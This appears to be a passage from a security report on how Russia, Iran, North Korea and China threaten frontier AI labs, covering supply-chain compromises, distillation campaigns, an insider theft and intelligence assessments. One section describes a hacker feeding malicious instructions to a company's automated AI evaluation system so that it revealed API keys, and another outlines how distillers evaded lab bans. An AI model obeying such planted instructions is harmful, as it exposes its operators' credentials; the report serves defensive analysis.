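The same group was probably responsible for the closest thing to a North Korean break-in at a frontier lab, the compromise of a free software package called axios. Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, which Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) gives as another name for MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Microsoft attributes it to Sapphire Sleet, which is also UNC1069, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. The attribution is fairly strong because two large companies with different customers agree on it.

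Programmers use axios to let their software exchange data with websites, and they download it about 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026 the hackers took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions. Both brought in a second package that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The security firm Huntress found 135 compromised machines, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The total is presumably higher, since Huntress can see only its own customers.

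OpenAI was one of the victims. An automated process for preparing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a poisoned version. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that this process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop and three other products. Macs use the signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so with a copy of the certificate, the hackers might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI revoked the certificate as a precaution and asked Mac users to update their apps.

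North Korean malware therefore ran inside a frontier lab's systems, but there is no sign that the hackers targeted OpenAI specifically. They poisoned a package that a huge number of companies use, and Google Cloud describes UNC1069 as a group that normally targets cryptocurrency. A signing certificate gives no direct access to model weights or training recipes.

OpenAI suffered a similar attack weeks later, through a package called TanStack. This time the malware got onto two employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence of harm to user data or intellectual property, and does not name a culprit. OpenAI had begun introducing protections against poisoned packages after the axios attack, but those two devices didn't have them yet.

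Malware from a popular package can reach a lab's source code even when the lab is already alert to the threat. The hackers copied credentials, but they might have copied code instead if they had wanted training recipes.

### Attempts on AI companies

The most determined known attempt to reach an unreleased model came from a criminal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker who had previously stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought $1.5–2.5 million for it. The hacker then targeted AI companies, and fed one company's automated system for evaluating AI malicious instructions that made it reveal its credentials, including API keys for several AI providers.

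The hacker then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and Anthropic says its own systems were never compromised.

This hacker had no known link to the Russian state, so the case shouldn't be counted as state activity. But it shows that someone outside a government considers an unreleased model worth pursuing and is willing to go through companies connected to a lab to get it. Russian intelligence could have the same idea. The hacker also wanted access to the model rather than its weights, which avoids having to move terabytes of data.

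North Korean hackers have targeted AI companies too, though no one has reported that they targeted frontier labs. A campaign of fake job interviews targeted more than 3,100 internet addresses connected to AI, cryptocurrency and finance companies, according to Munene's *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs*. Recorded Future (2026), which tracked the campaign, says the operation first became known for targeting programmers mainly in the cryptocurrency industry. The term "AI company" can include any business that builds a chatbot into its product, and the targeted addresses weren't necessarily compromised.

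### The 2023 OpenAI breach

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Under this report's definitions, the breach was an intrusion and probably also the theft of part of a recipe. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no public evidence connects the breach to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

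OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, partly because the hacker had taken no customer data. The public learned about it some 15 months later from journalists, who had heard about it from sources.

The axios case became public within weeks, probably largely because OpenAI had to ask millions of Mac users to update their apps and could hardly withhold the reason. Customers don't have to do anything when trade secrets are stolen, so a company that discovers such a theft may have little reason to announce it and several reasons not to, including embarrassment and a wish to keep watching the intruder.

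### What silence proves

The table's misuse row is full and its theft row is empty, partly because labs can detect misuse much more easily than theft. A hacker who uses Claude sends every request to Anthropic's computers, while one who copies a lab's files tries to leave no trace. The table could therefore look like this even if many thefts had occurred.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that, before looking at the published cases, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the three states has secretly broken into a frontier lab. Suppose also that such intrusions stay unreported 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 contain an intrusion, and 240 of those produce no report. The other 700 contain no intrusion and also produce no report. The chance of an intrusion, given that there is no report, is then:

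240 ÷ (240 + 700) = 25.5%, or about 26%.

The silence has lowered the estimate by only about four percentage points. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Chance before looking | 80% stay unreported | 50% stay unreported | 20% stay unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

These figures are only illustrative. The 30% is a guess, and informed people could defend very different numbers. The 80% is also a guess, because measuring it would require a count of unreported intrusions. RAND's experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which suggests a high figure but not a specific one. The calculation also treats all intrusions alike, although the theft of a password and the theft of a model would have very different chances of becoming public.

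The lack of recent reports is even weaker evidence that no intrusion occurred. If hidden intrusions take a year or more to surface, as OpenAI's did, hardly any from autumn 2026 would be public by December. If 95% were still unreported, the lack of reports would lower the estimated probability of an intrusion from 30% to just 29%.

The lack of public reports still has some value as evidence, because investigators do find some state hackers who are after AI. Google has caught a Chinese group targeting AI research at North American universities and other institutions, according to Ynetnews. The same investigators watch Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups, and have published nothing similar about them. The value of this evidence depends on whether companies keep publishing what they find. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned after Anthropic's report that companies would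 stop sharing such findings if nobody encouraged or required them to, Martin reports.

The thief's motive also affects how much we can infer from the lack of public reports. Iran would publish emails it stole to embarrass a lab, and a North Korean group seeking a ransom would at least have to tell the victim. If only 5% of thefts meant for publication stayed hidden, the same 30% prior probability of a theft would fall to about 2%, so the absence of a leak is good evidence that Iran hasn't carried out such a theft. Russia's SVR would try to keep a theft secret for as long as it could, as it did at SolarWinds.

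## How Western intelligence services rank the three states

Intelligence services see things that companies and journalists don't, so their public assessments might fill some gaps in the record of attacks on AI companies. The assessments cover Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking at length but contain very little about AI labs.

### How the American assessment is made

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes a report on worldwide threats each year, as US law requires. ODNI's National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, works on the text with the other agencies. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) uses information available on 14 March and looks mainly at the year ahead. It spends less than two of its 34 pages on cyber threats. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director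 of National Intelligence, summarised it for a Senate committee on 18 March.

American analysts are supposed to express likelihood in terms from a fixed scale, set by the ODNI directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203. The percentages below come from *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026).

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
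| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Britain's scale is similar. When its National Cyber Security Centre called it "highly likely" that Russian hackers wanted vaccine research, it meant 80–90%.

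Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think something likely but have low confidence because the evidence comes from a single informant. In 2004, after a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered checks on whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly. Analysts now have to explain the basis for their confidence, but the public assessment of 2026 gives no confidence levels for its cyber judgements, so readers can't tell which ones rest on intercepted messages and which on news reports.

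The percentages are also less exact than they look. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share used the official scale, and that most analysts just write "likely" or "unlikely".

A theft that depends on two likely conditions may still be unlikely. Suppose analysts judge that Russia likely wants a lab's recipes and will likely get them if it tries. If each "likely" means 55%, the chance of a theft is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. If each means 80%, the chance is 64%.

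The phrases that sound most like a ranking, such as "most active" or "sophisticated", have no probability attached and no fixed definition.

### Why the order of names is not a ranking

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) warned that the order of its topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. The 2025 and 2026 editions omit the warning, but it still applies. Gabbard told the Senate that the 2026 assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, which is why it begins with border security and drugs.

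The order in which countries are listed is also a poor guide to how serious a threat each is judged to be. In 2026 ODNI named the cyber threats as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in that order, but it described North Korea's hackers in much stronger terms than Iran's. One passage on missiles lists China, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, which is alphabetical order.

Explicit comparisons are more informative, but in 2026 the written assessment and Gabbard's Senate testimony disagreed on the most important one. The written assessment calls China alone the "most active and persistent" cyber threat and describes Russia as a persistent and advanced one. Gabbard told senators that China and Russia together were the most persistent and active. She used almost the same words the next day in her statement to a House committee, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026),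 so it wasn't a slip.

The written version is probably a better guide than Gabbard's testimony. The agencies worked on it together, and it matches the 2024 and 2025 editions, which also put China alone at the top. Gabbard may have merged two sentences to save time. ODNI never explained the difference, so her testimony is weak evidence that Russia has caught up with China.

### The three states in the 2026 assessment

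**Russia.** ODNI sees Russia as a threat for both spying and destructive attacks. It says Russia and China are continuing to "pre-position", or get into systems such as power grids in advance so they can disrupt them in a crisis. In 2025, ODNI mentioned only Russia's past attempts to do this.

**Iran.** Gabbard called the Iranian regime intact but largely degraded. However, she was describing its leaders and armed forces, and the war was less than three weeks old. ODNI's evidence on Iran's hackers came mostly from earlier events. The hackers had succeeded against weak opponents such as Albania, but in the 12-day war of June 2025 Iran had struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks or respond to them. ODNI nevertheless thought Iran remained intent on attacking American networks.

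ODNI also reported that a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. The description fits the attack on Stryker. Fifty terabytes is 25 times the size of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier, so the claim, if true, would show that Iranian hackers can take far more data than a set of weights from a large American company. But ODNI didn't confirm the figure, and the group had good reason to exaggerate.

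ODNI calls North Korea's programme "sophisticated and agile" and says it aims to evade sanctions, steal money for the armed forces and fill gaps in weapons programmes. It also warns that North Korea increasingly uses human insiders to get around security measures, which threatens even well-defended targets. This warning is probably the assessment's most useful judgement for a frontier lab, although ODNI doesn't mention labs.

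ODNI does not mention Russia, Iran or North Korea in its pages on AI. It names China as the most capable competitor and says China wants to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. Those pages cover competition, chips and military uses, and ODNI does not name AI developers as targets there or in its cyber pages. Narrower official documents, including a September 2026 advisory on distillation, do cover the labs.

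Gabbard's only example of hackers using AI was an August 2025 case in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort hospitals, government bodies and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes this as a Chinese operation, but Gabbard named no country in either opening statement. Her description matches a case Anthropic published in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code. The case involved misuse of an AI product, so it provides no evidence about attempts to steal one.

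### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table compares how ODNI described each state's hackers in three successive years.

| State | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Most active and persistent threat | The same, with two campaigns named | The same, with no campaigns named |
| Russia | Enduring global threat, though busy with Ukraine | Advanced, with repeated success against sensitive targets | Persistent and advanced; still pre-positioning |
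| Iran | Major threat; willing to attack stronger countries | Major threat; leaders encourage more aggression | A threat; successful against weak targets |
| North Korea | Sophisticated and agile | Steals hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Sophisticated and agile; steals at least $1 billion a year |

ODNI changed its description of Iran the most, dropping the word "major" and putting more emphasis on Iran's failures. The change may reflect Iran's poor performance in June 2025, but it came just before Iran's more dangerous attacks on American utilities and the supermarket attack that France blames on Iran.

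North Korea's case shows why small changes in wording deserve little weight. ODNI called its cyber programme "sophisticated and agile" in 2024, left the phrase out in 2025 and brought it back in 2026. North Korea's hackers probably didn't become less capable in 2025, the year they carried out the Bybit theft.

The structure also changed. In 2024 the four states came first, each with its own chapter. In 2025 they came after drug traffickers and terrorists. By 2026 they had only short overviews within the sections on their regions, and some useful detail was gone. In 2025 ODNI had written that Russian chipmakers could produce only fairly old designs, with 65-nanometre features, and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. Leading chipmakers moved past 28 nanometres more than a decade ago. ODNI had also listed the aerospace, submarine and hypersonic industries as possible targets of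 North Korean espionage.

In the 2025 edition, ODNI also thought China was the state most able to threaten American interests, but more cautious than Russia, Iran and North Korea about damaging its economy and reputation. This matters for AI labs because North Korea, unlike a Chinese company with foreign customers, has almost nothing to lose if investigators catch it with stolen weights.

### Cooperation among the four

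The differences between the four states would matter less if they shared what they stole. A training recipe taken by North Korean hackers could end up in a Chinese lab, and a Russian break-in could help Iran.

In 2025 ODNI gave cooperation among these states its own chapter and described it as growing rapidly. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, another American threat report that year put the subject ahead of the assessments of individual countries (FDD, 2025). ODNI's most relevant example was that Russia had offered Iran help with weapons, intelligence and cyber capabilities in return for drones.

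A year later ODNI was more sceptical. It described the relationships as limited and mostly bilateral, and wrote that the idea of "adversary alignment" overstates how much the countries cooperate. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 chapter used the word "alignment" but also called the cooperation uneven and mostly bilateral.

The later view fits the evidence on AI better. There is no public case of one of the four states passing a stolen AI asset to another. ODNI's examples are mostly trades in which each side gets something it badly needs, such as North Korean troops and shells in exchange for Russian money and military technology. One government could sell stolen weights to another in a similar one-off deal. Neither assessment suggests a standing arrangement to share technology.

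### How allied services see them

Other governments rank the same states differently, partly because they face different dangers. The table gives examples from assessments published between 2023 and 2025.

| Country | On China | On Russia, Iran or North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 | Highly sophisticated and capable | Russia is capable and irresponsible |
| Canada, 2024 | The most sophisticated and active state threat | Russia wants to destabilise Canada and its allies; Iran harasses opponents but tries to limit escalation |
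| Netherlands, 2023 and 2025 | The greatest threat to economic security | Russia carried out the first known cyber sabotage of a Dutch public service |
| Germany, 2025 | One of the main sources of espionage | Russia and Iran are also main sources, along with Turkey |
| South Korea, 2024 | 5% of attacks on public bodies | North Korea was behind 80% |

The South Korean National Intelligence Service's figures for 2023 show how much a ranking depends on what analysts measure. North Korea accounted for 80% of the attacks and China for 5%, a ratio of 16 to 1. When the service weighted the attacks by severity, the shares were 68% and 21%, or about 3 to 1.

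The Dutch judgements are the most useful for AI labs because they separate economic threats from sabotage. China ranks first for technology theft, while Russia stands out for disruption. An AI lab would therefore look first at China if it was worried about its training methods being stolen, and at Russia if it was worried about attacks on its data centres.

North Korea's absence from Germany's list of main sources of espionage doesn't show that it poses little threat to German AI companies. North Korean IT workers also look for jobs in Europe, and a German AI company could hire one as easily as an American company could.

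### National threats and threats to AI labs

All of these services rank threats to their country as a whole. Russia's high ranking in the American assessment reflects its spying on the government, its access to infrastructure and its experience of using cyberattacks in war. North Korea's ranking owes a lot to cryptocurrency theft. Both states could rank as high without ever attacking an AI lab.

Suppose one state carries out 1,000 operations a year against American targets, including one against an AI lab, and a second state carries out 100, including ten against AI labs. An intelligence service would rightly call the first state more active, even though the second carries out ten times as many operations against the labs.

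These assessments are still good evidence of skill. If American agencies say that Russia's hackers are advanced, a lab should assume they could use the same skills against it. The assessments are weaker evidence of intent, because ODNI describes what each state wants from the United States in general. They are weakest as evidence of opportunity, which depends on each lab's own defences.

### Whether the assessment understates the danger

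Montgomery and Yang (2026), both of FDD, argue in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the American assessment understates cyber risks because its language on specific ongoing operations is hedged. In particular, ThreatCluster's *2026 Intelligence Assessment Highlights Cyber Threats from Adversaries* notes that the assessment doesn't name Volt Typhoon, a campaign to gain access to American infrastructure for use in a crisis, or Salt Typhoon, which broke into telephone companies. ODNI had named both in 2025.

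The omission makes the assessment less useful to companies, but both campaigns are Chinese, so putting them back would make China look more dangerous without changing the descriptions of Russia, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery and Yang also give the general analysis of cyber threats a "strong grade", so their complaint is about missing detail more than the ranking.

Political influence on the assessments is harder to judge. The 2026 assessment praises President Trump's border policy, and its priorities follow his strategy. Defense One points out that it contains nothing meaningful about AI in election interference or disinformation, a prominent subject at the 2024 hearing. It adds that Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts against misinformation over the previous two years. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, weeks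 after the council had contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela's links to a criminal gang. Her office said she was taking politics out of intelligence, while critics accused her of politicizing it.

The cyber ranking shows less sign of political influence. In March 2026 the administration was seeking a peace deal with Moscow and wanted to protect a trade agreement with Beijing, so it had reasons to play down both threats. Gabbard still put both countries at the top.

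Secrecy is a bigger problem for anyone using these assessments to judge the danger to AI labs. If American intelligence found Russia's SVR inside a lab's network, publishing this would prompt the SVR to change its methods and might reveal how the Americans had found it. The agencies would have good reason to warn the lab privately and leave the case out of the public report. A few people at the labs may therefore know much more about these three states than ODNI has published.

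## Comparison with China, and how analysts rank the threats

Most Western services rank China first for espionage or economic theft, and the public evidence about AI companies puts it further ahead. American agencies have named six Chinese companies that they accuse of copying American models, and a jury has convicted a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to build a business in China. No similar accusation or conviction is known involving Russia, Iran or North Korea. The closest case is that of a Russian engineer whom a Dutch court sentenced in 2025, but he passed on information from chip companies.

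### Six companies and millions of requests

In April 2026 the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

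The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the labs' bans on Chinese users. When a lab blocked one route, their software switched to another. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

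Anthropic had earlier disclosed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that these contained 150–400 billion tokens, or 50–133 billion per company if split evenly. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model, so each share would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large. CNAS exaggerates in calling the difference "orders of magnitude", but it is still a great deal of training material.

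Some details in the advisory are wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The main accusation doesn't depend on this list, since Anthropic and OpenAI had documented such campaigns themselves.

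It is less clear how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' model development. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had told a Senate committee in April that several other factors were at least as important, and that Chinese engineers were innovative (Toner 2026). America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind because their developers copy each new American model. But the gap would also stay the same if both sides were simply improving at the same speed. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and nobody outside the companies has the materials to do it.

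### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

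The files covered chips and the software that runs Google's AI data centres. They were more like technical know-how than model weights, because they described how to build and run the machines that train models. Ding needed no hacking skills to take them, and he was still at Google in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first upload.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that no trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and that Ding had merely come to want to "make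 money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

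### Companies and the Chinese state

The six companies used the labs' services under false pretences to improve their own products, and Ding was an employee who wanted to get rich, so neither case is an example of a state hacking a lab. The agencies say the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but the government could have known about it without ordering it. The closest public evidence of the Chinese state hacking to get AI technology is Google's report of a group that targeted AI research at universities and other institutions.

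Chinese companies are less separate from the state than this suggests. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group whose hacking platforms the US Justice Department seized in August. The group targeted NASA and the US Senate, among others, and worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Just Security argues that abilities copied by Chinese companies can reach the country's military and intelligence services. CNAS cites an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, which has worked with a Chinese firm on a system built on DeepSeek. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the army's use of one doesn't show that DeepSeek is working for the army.

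### Why a recipe is worth more in China

China has many companies that could use a stolen recipe immediately. Suppose, as before, that a recipe cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of 2.8. A Chinese developer with 100,000 chips would gain the equivalent of another 180,000. A Russian developer with 5,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 9,000, and an Iranian or North Korean team with 16 would gain the equivalent of 29, too few to help train a large model.

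The benefit can also last for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had stolen the method before publication wouldn't have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve every later model. A country needs to keep training new models to benefit this way, and of the four, only China does so near the frontier.

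American export controls strengthen China's motive for theft, because its developers have the engineers and electricity to do more but are short of chips. However, these developers also have alternatives, such as distillation and their own research, which make any single theft less valuable to them.

### Four states and three purposes

The table gives a threat level for each state and purpose. Confidence refers to the quality of the public evidence, so a low threat can have medium confidence. All the judgements are inferences, and a single confirmed break-in at a lab could change several of them.

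| State | Own use | Resale | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High. Six companies accused of distillation; Ding's theft. Confidence: high | Low. Its developers use what they copy and give good models away. Confidence: medium | Medium. Hackers already inside American infrastructure; control of data-centre parts. Confidence: low |
| Russia | Medium. Skilled spies, and AI companies short of chips. Confidence: medium | Low to medium. A Russian broker has resold stolen American hacking tools. Confidence: low | Medium. NotPetya, leaks and access to infrastructure. Confidence: low |
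| Iran | Low. No AI developer that could build on a stolen model. Confidence: medium | Low. No known attempt to sell AI technology. Confidence: low | High in the Gulf, low in the United States. Strikes on Amazon's data centres. Confidence: high for the Gulf |
| North Korea | Low. Very few chips; Kimsuky's experiments were elementary. Confidence: medium | Medium. Has offered stolen data for sale, but cryptocurrency pays better. Confidence: low | Low. The Sony attack, but little to gain from a repeat. Confidence: low |

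China ranks first for theft for its own use, North Korea for theft for resale, and Iran for disruption. The ranking for disruption also depends on where the target is. Iran is the obvious danger to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, while Russia and China have much better means than Iran of disrupting one in Texas.

American data centres contain Chinese-made parts, which gives China a way to disrupt AI labs that Russia, Iran and North Korea lack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. China could also delay deliveries. But Chinese AI companies have a good reason to want the American labs to stay online for now, because they can distil the labs' models only while those models are answering questions.

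### Which threat analysts put first

Of the analyses that treat China as the main threat, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. On the American intelligence scale, that phrase would mean at least 95% likely. IAPS is more measured, naming both China and Russia as states that may want to steal from AI data centres or sabotage them. It singles out Chinese operations as particularly capable because Chinese groups have stayed hidden in important American networks for months or years.

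No public evidence confirms that China has penetrated every lab, though secrecy could explain the lack of evidence. A better objection to ranking China first is that the ranking makes sense for theft but not for every kind of attack. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article about *America's Superintelligence Project*, describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The published version leaves out how the attack would work, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is true, Russia, Iran and North Korea could easily afford it, although they might lack the skill or access to carry it out.

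Other analysts worry less about who steals a model than about who gets it next. RAND warned in 2024 that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes nonproliferation one of its three core strategies, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary, and gives particular attention to rogue actors. On this view, a theft by North Korea could be as bad as one by China, because the weights might reach terrorists or criminals either way.

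The risk that a stolen model leaks further grows with the number of states that hold a copy. If each state had an independent 10% chance of losing control of its copy each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 10% with one state holding a copy and about 34% (1 − 0.9^4) with all four.

But free models catch up within months, so a leak does lasting harm only if the stolen model could do something irreversible in that time, such as help someone design a weapon. Russia's SVR would guard a stolen model to keep its advantage, while Iran might publish one. The argument is therefore strongest when the model is unreleased and has dangerous abilities, and the thief has no interest in keeping it secret.

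A third group of arguments concerns sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will attack a rival's AI projects rather than let it build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mostly discusses China but notes that Russia may have more reason to carry out such attacks, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. This comes close to saying that Russia is more likely to sabotage a lab than to steal from it, though Delaney doesn't make that comparison.

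Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, and about a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. An estimate for Russia would need its own inputs, and the first probability might be lower if Putin believes his own claim that the most advanced AI no longer guarantees superiority.

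The main reason to doubt that Russia would sabotage a US lab is fear of escalation. Delaney makes this argument about China, and it applies to Russia too, since an attack on American soil could lead to war between nuclear powers. But this fear does not fully restrain Russia, because suspected Russian sabotage in Europe has increased sharply since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Launching cyberattacks or hiring criminals to cut a cable would be less risky than using missiles, but would do less damage. Unless Russia comes much closer to war with the United States, it seems more likely to spy on a lab there than to sabotage one.

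The argument is much stronger for Iran, which has already bombed data centres and has little use for a stolen model. Still, the record makes sabotage look more common relative to theft than it is, because a burning building is easy to see and a lab may not notice that someone has copied its files.

### Whether the four would share what they stole

The abilities of American AI models already reach Russia, Iran and North Korea through China, without any secret deal. If the September advisory is right, Kimi K3 learned partly from Claude Fable 5, and anyone in Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang can download Kimi K3. Lee says that Chinese models are increasingly popular with hackers because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards, and that the companies that make them don't report criminal misuse.

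There is no public case of one of the four countries passing stolen weights or recipes to another, but some have traded other things. In February 2026 the US government sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company does business as Operation Zero, over the theft and resale of secret American hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The sanctions also covered an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) notes. So Russia has a market for stolen American technology. But hacking tools are small, and testing one on an ordinary computer is much easier than checking a recipe or running a huge model.

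Chinese companies have also helped Iran in wartime. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) announced sanctions on four entities, including for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The supplier of an image keeps the satellite and can stop selling at any time. Similarly, a state with a stolen AI model could run it on its own chips and answer another country's questions. The other country would get what it needed without getting a file it could copy or resell, so sharing access seems more likely than sharing weights.

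Russia could offer a stolen recipe to China in return for chips. Suppose a Chinese developer with 100,000 chips gave Russia 5,000 of them for a recipe that cut its computing needs by a factor of 2.8. The developer's remaining 95,000 chips would do the work of 266,000, and Russia would get hardware it can't easily buy. But the developer might already know an equally good method, and it would have to trust Russia's description of the recipe before handing over the chips.

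A Chinese company would also risk its foreign business. The sanctions over Ding's theft cover his company and the investment funds connected to him, and they bar Americans from buying significant stakes in any of them. Such sanctions would do less harm to a state-owned laboratory with no foreign investors.

The need for secrecy limits such trade even between friendly governments. If the SVR had access to a frontier lab, offering the lab's files to China would reveal that access to people outside its control. A careless message or a Western informant on the Chinese side could then alert the lab to the intrusion. The SVR would make the deal only if it expected to gain more from it than from continuing to read the lab's secrets, including those of its next model.
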